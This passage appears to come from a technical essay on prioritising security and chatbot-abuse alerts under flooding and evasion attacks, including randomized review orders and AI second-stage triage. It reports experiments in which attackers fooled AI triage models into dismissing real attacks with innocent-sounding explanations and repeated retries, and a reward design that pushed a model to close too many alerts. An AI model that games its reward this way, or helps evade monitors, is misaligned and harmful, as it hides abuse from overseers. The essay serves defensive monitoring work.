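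A fixed review order also helps evaders who send no bait, because they can choose attacks whose alerts come last. Suppose there are two types of alert, reviewers have time for only one type a day, and a missed attack does 1 unit of damage if it is type A and 2 units if it is type B. If reviewers always choose B, the attacker uses A and does 1 unit of damage. If they toss a fair coin, the attacker uses B and does 1 unit on average. But if they choose B with probability two thirds, either attack does an average of 0.67 units.

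*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) extends this reasoning to many alert types. The defender assigns a probability to each possible order of the types, draws one order each day, and reviews alerts in that order until time runs out. The attacker knows the probabilities and picks the attack that benefits them most. Within a type, reviewers can open alerts in random order so that the attacker gains nothing from timing the attack.

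Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard, so Laszka and colleagues devised a shortcut. They tried it on access logs from a hospital's medical records, where the system raises an alert if, for example, an employee opens the record of a patient with the same surname. The three departments they studied produced about 20,600 false alerts per working day. The shortcut came very close to the best solution. But they didn't compare it with a fixed order, so the test shows the calculation is practical but not how much randomizing helps.

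Tong, Laszka and colleagues did make that comparison in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*. Their model is a game played over many periods. The attacker can see which alerts are still unread and what the reviewers inspected earlier, while the defender sees only the number of alerts of each type. Software repeatedly trains each side to beat the other's current mix of strategies, until neither can improve much.

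The tests used recorded network traffic and Suricata, a free intrusion detector, which raised an average of 91,800 false alerts every half hour. In some tests, reviewers could inspect 1,000 of these. The trained policy did 50% better than dividing reviews evenly among alert types, and the even division did significantly better than Suricata's built-in priorities. The built-in priorities failed largely because the attacker could pick attacks whose alerts reviewers rarely opened. Misjudging the attacker's resources made the trained policy only about 5% worse.

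These games cover evasion better than flooding. Tong and colleagues assume that false alerts come from ordinary traffic at rates the defender knows, and that the attacker never sends bait. They also have reviewers inspect every alert of a type that harmless traffic never triggers, and they deduct that time from the budget for all other alerts. This policy is sensible against an evader, but a flooder can learn from it exactly which alerts to imitate.

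Reserving some time for each type limits the damage. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) adds such a limit to the random ordering. If reviewers in the chatbot example set aside 300 reviews for each of four types, a flood of one type leaves 900 reviews for the others. Tedesco and Aickelin's token buckets protect alerts in a similar way. An attacker can still hide in the flooded type, and so would flood the type that the real attack will trigger.

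### Making some alerts less noticeable

Interruptions also reduce review capacity. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu model what they call an informational denial-of-service attack, in which bait and real attacks arrive one after another. Reviewers in the model work less efficiently once too many alerts have arrived. When a reviewer opens an alert, the software makes up to three of the following alerts less noticeable. It uses the results of earlier inspections to learn how many to play down.

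For the simplest case, Huang and Zhu assume that alerts arrive at random at an average rate *β*, an inspection takes time *d*, and the reviewer drops the current alert whenever a visible new one appears. If the software completely hides the next *m* alerts, the chance of finishing an inspection is:

P(finish) = e^(−*βd*) × (1 + *βd* + (*βd*)²/2! + … + (*βd*)^*m*/*m*!)

This leaves out cases in which the reviewer has enough time but still can't decide. Hiding more alerts always makes the reviewer more likely to finish the current one, but the reviewer also opens fewer. Multiplying the chance of finishing an inspection by the number of alerts opened out of every 100 that arrive gives the number of inspections finished per 100 alerts.

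| Alerts hidden after each one opened | If one alert arrives per inspection time | If three arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 5 |
| 1 | 37 | 10 |
| 2 | 31 | 14 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 |

By this count, hiding alerts helps when they arrive much faster than the reviewer can inspect them, and can hurt at a slower pace.

Huang and Zhu simulated whole 24-hour shifts with a more detailed model. The best strategy reduced the estimated cost of an attack by up to 20%, from $1,527 to $1,221 in one case. The benefit disappeared when bait was cheap and made up more than 80% of the attacker's alerts. Bait makes up 98% in the chatbot example, so the method may fail in the kind of flood it is meant for. Huang and Zhu also simulated the reviewers and didn't test the strategy on people.

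An evader could also exploit the method. The software uses the label of the alert under inspection to decide how many of the next alerts to hide, before it knows what they will be. An attacker could trigger a bait alert that looks important and follow it immediately with the real attack. An earlier version, in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, highlights alerts at regular intervals, and an attacker who learned the interval could time the attack to fall between highlighted alerts.

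### A second stage of AI review

An AI model can read alerts far faster than people can. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of items are harmful, and the first stage flags 90% of the harmful items and 30% of the harmless ones. Only 14% of its alerts are real. A second stage that keeps 85% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones raises the share of real alerts to 57%, but the two stages together miss 23.5% of harmful items, compared with 10% for the first stage alone.

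The loss depends on what happens to the alerts the AI rejects. This table applies the same 85% and 10% to the chatbot service.

| What the AI does with alerts it judges harmless | No flood | 5,000 bait alerts that it judges like other false ones | 5,000 bait alerts that all fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI stage | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Closes them | 77 | 77 | 18 |
| Moves them to the back of the queue | 90 | 78 | 18 |

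Moving alerts to the back of the queue is clearly better if reviewers would otherwise have time to spare. Closing them saves much more work, leaving only about 180 alerts to read on an ordinary day, but reviewers would miss 13 harmful conversations.

The calculation assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". Different kinds of model tend to share fewer mistakes. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that only 23% of errors overlapped between a simple classifier and a larger neural model.

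Results from tests of AI triage vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 48 of 50 real alerts and all 50 false ones from one dataset. On a second, it correctly judged 4 of 5 real alerts and all 30 false ones. The scores are impressive, but the samples were small, and real alerts were far more common than in most queues.

Canale found much greater losses. Earlier stages in the simulated network had detected 39 attacks. The table shows how many false positives reached people and how many of those attacks disappeared from the queue.

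| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives but lost 31% to 44% of the attacks, even though nobody was trying to fool them.

Canale then had an attacker add text to fields it controlled and retry after seeing each verdict. Direct instructions to the model rarely worked, but innocent explanations for the suspicious activity did. Of the attacks that flash-lite had not already dismissed, it dismissed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and that figure did not rise within four. The attacker's gains from retrying against flash-lite are another reason to keep a monitor's verdicts secret.

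Restricting the AI's authority helped much more than telling it to be careful. In the full design, the riskiest alerts go straight to people, and Gemini 4 may close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. This cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Of the 25 detected attacks that depended on its verdict, the model dismissed none, but in three further simulations it dismissed 4 of 23.

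A flooder could exploit this rule with bait that looks risky enough to skip the AI and go directly to the human queue. Sending everything through the AI would stop some of that bait but put the most serious real alerts at risk. A reasonable compromise might be to set a separate limit on the direct route and send the overflow to the AI for ranking only. Canale's attacker did not test this kind of flooding, having tried only to get alerts closed and never to trigger more of them.

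Training a model to clear the queue can also make it too willing to dismiss alerts. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a false alert and −1 for closing a real one. Sending an alert to review earned 0 points if it was false and 0.5 if it was real. For an alert with probability *p* of being real, closing earns more on average if:

(1 − *p*) − *p* > 0.5 × *p*

This holds whenever *p* is below 40%, so the reward favored closing an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterward, it closed 43% to 86% of them in six runs. Canale considers the reward a plausible explanation for the increase but couldn't test it directly.

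An attacker can also try to overload the AI stage. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing AI triage takes three to five seconds per alert and describes this as too slow for real-time work. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds and cost up to $0.009 per alert. At that price, a flood of 5,000 alerts would cost the chatbot service only about $45. But at the 250 alarms a second that Stick produced, the service would pay about $8,100 an hour and need to run about 1,500 reviews at once. Text that makes a model reason at length, as in Zhou and colleagues' attack, would raise both the hourly cost and the number of simultaneous reviews.

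Some large AI companies already use two automated stages, and what triggers the second affects how easily an attacker can flood it. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguard against biological misuse, in which a fast classifier flags biology questions and a reasoning model then checks whether the user may see the answer. Any harmless biology question can presumably reach the second stage, so an attacker's messages don't need to look harmful. Anthropic's probe screens for signs of harm instead and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. On a service with a million conversations a day, an attacker would have to add about 55,000 that trigger the probe to double the second stage's work.

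An operator under that pressure may be tempted to send less to later stages. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, sending fewer uncertain prompts to the last stage meant missing more harmful ones. Canale compared other ways to handle too much log data. Queuing the data lost no attacks but delayed detection by hours or days, while dropping data kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. Dropping only the least useful logs preserved detection, though it couldn't limit the delay if too much data remained. An evader would then try to act where the only evidence would be in the dropped logs.

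### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

None of these measures finds harmful content that never triggers an alert, and random checks rarely find it. The chatbot service's monitor misses 10 harmful conversations a day. If reviewers read 200 unflagged conversations a day, they would find one of the missed ones every 500 days on average. They have time for only 110 extra reviews a day, so the other 90 would replace reviews of alerts, reducing the expected catch by about seven harmful conversations a day.

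Even if a random sample of 200 conversations contains nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all conversations are harmful. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean about 15,000 harmful ones daily.

Reviewers should therefore concentrate on groups where evasion is more likely. These could include conversations that scored just below the threshold, accounts that had several requests blocked before one went through, and conversations on which two different monitors disagree, as in Leong's test. If 5 of the 10 missed conversations are in a group of 1,000, reviewing 100 of that group a day will find one every two days on average.

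To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to weight each harmful conversation that reviewers find according to the share of its group they read. If they read 10% of a group, each harmful conversation they find represents about ten. This works only if every group has some chance of being sampled, so reviewers still need to read a small random sample of all the other traffic. That sample also prevents an evader from finding a group that nobody ever checks.

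A flooder can dilute a suspicious group without triggering any alerts. Adding 9,000 harmless conversations that score just below the threshold would expand the group from 1,000 to 10,000, and 100 reviews would then find one harmful conversation every 20 days. Limiting samples per account helps here too, but is again weak against an attacker who has many accounts.

### Testing a monitor against both attacks

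A test should report the true positive rate together with the number of harmful items that reviewers would catch during a specified flood of false alarms. Canale uses a similar measure, the share of attacks a system finds before it exceeds ten false positives a day. The true positive rate alone would have favored the worse of two systems. One, a set of simple rules, detected 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day, and it found only 1% within a limit of 100 a day. The other detected 62% in total and 49% within a limit of ten a day.

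Canale's false positives came from ordinary activity, so a flood test needs to add bait. Testers should report what they knew about the defenses, how many bait alerts they sent, from how many accounts, and how high the alerts scored. If disguises reduce the true positive rate to 60%, the results for the chatbot service with a cap of four alerts per account might look like this.

| Test | Harmful conversations caught, out of 100 |
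|---|---|
| No attack | 90 |
| Disguised requests only | 60 |
| 5,000 blatant bait alerts from 50 accounts | 84 |
| 5,000 blatant bait alerts from 5,000 accounts | 18 |
| Disguised requests and 5,000 bait alerts from 5,000 accounts | 12 |

The test should include attack types that the developers didn't have in mind when they tuned the monitor. After tuning the rules, Canale wrote new types of attack. The rules' detection rate fell from 85% to 22% on these, and a more sophisticated system's rate fell from 97% to 30%.

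These calculations assume that reviewers judge every alert correctly. To check this in live use, the operator can put known harmful cases into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers open 16 of 20 such cases and correctly judge 12, the operator knows they missed four for lack of time and four through misjudgment. A few of these cases should trigger the alerts that reviewers most often dismiss, because an attacker may have taught reviewers to dismiss them. The operator also needs to change the cases regularly, or reviewers will recognize them and the results will look better than they should.

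The operator should decide before any attack who may loosen a threshold and on what evidence. An attacker can create a long queue, so queue length alone isn't enough. The team can have people label a random sample of traffic to see whether the monitor has become worse at judging ordinary users. It can also rescore the suspected bait to check that the proposed threshold would remove enough of it from the queue to be worthwhile.

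The person who approves the change should be accountable for both missed harm and the backlog, since someone judged only on the backlog has a strong incentive to approve it. An emergency change should expire automatically, perhaps after a day. Until then, the monitor should keep logging conversations that score between the two thresholds. In the example, 30 of the 90 harmful conversations it would normally flag fall in that range, and reviewers can review them after the flood.
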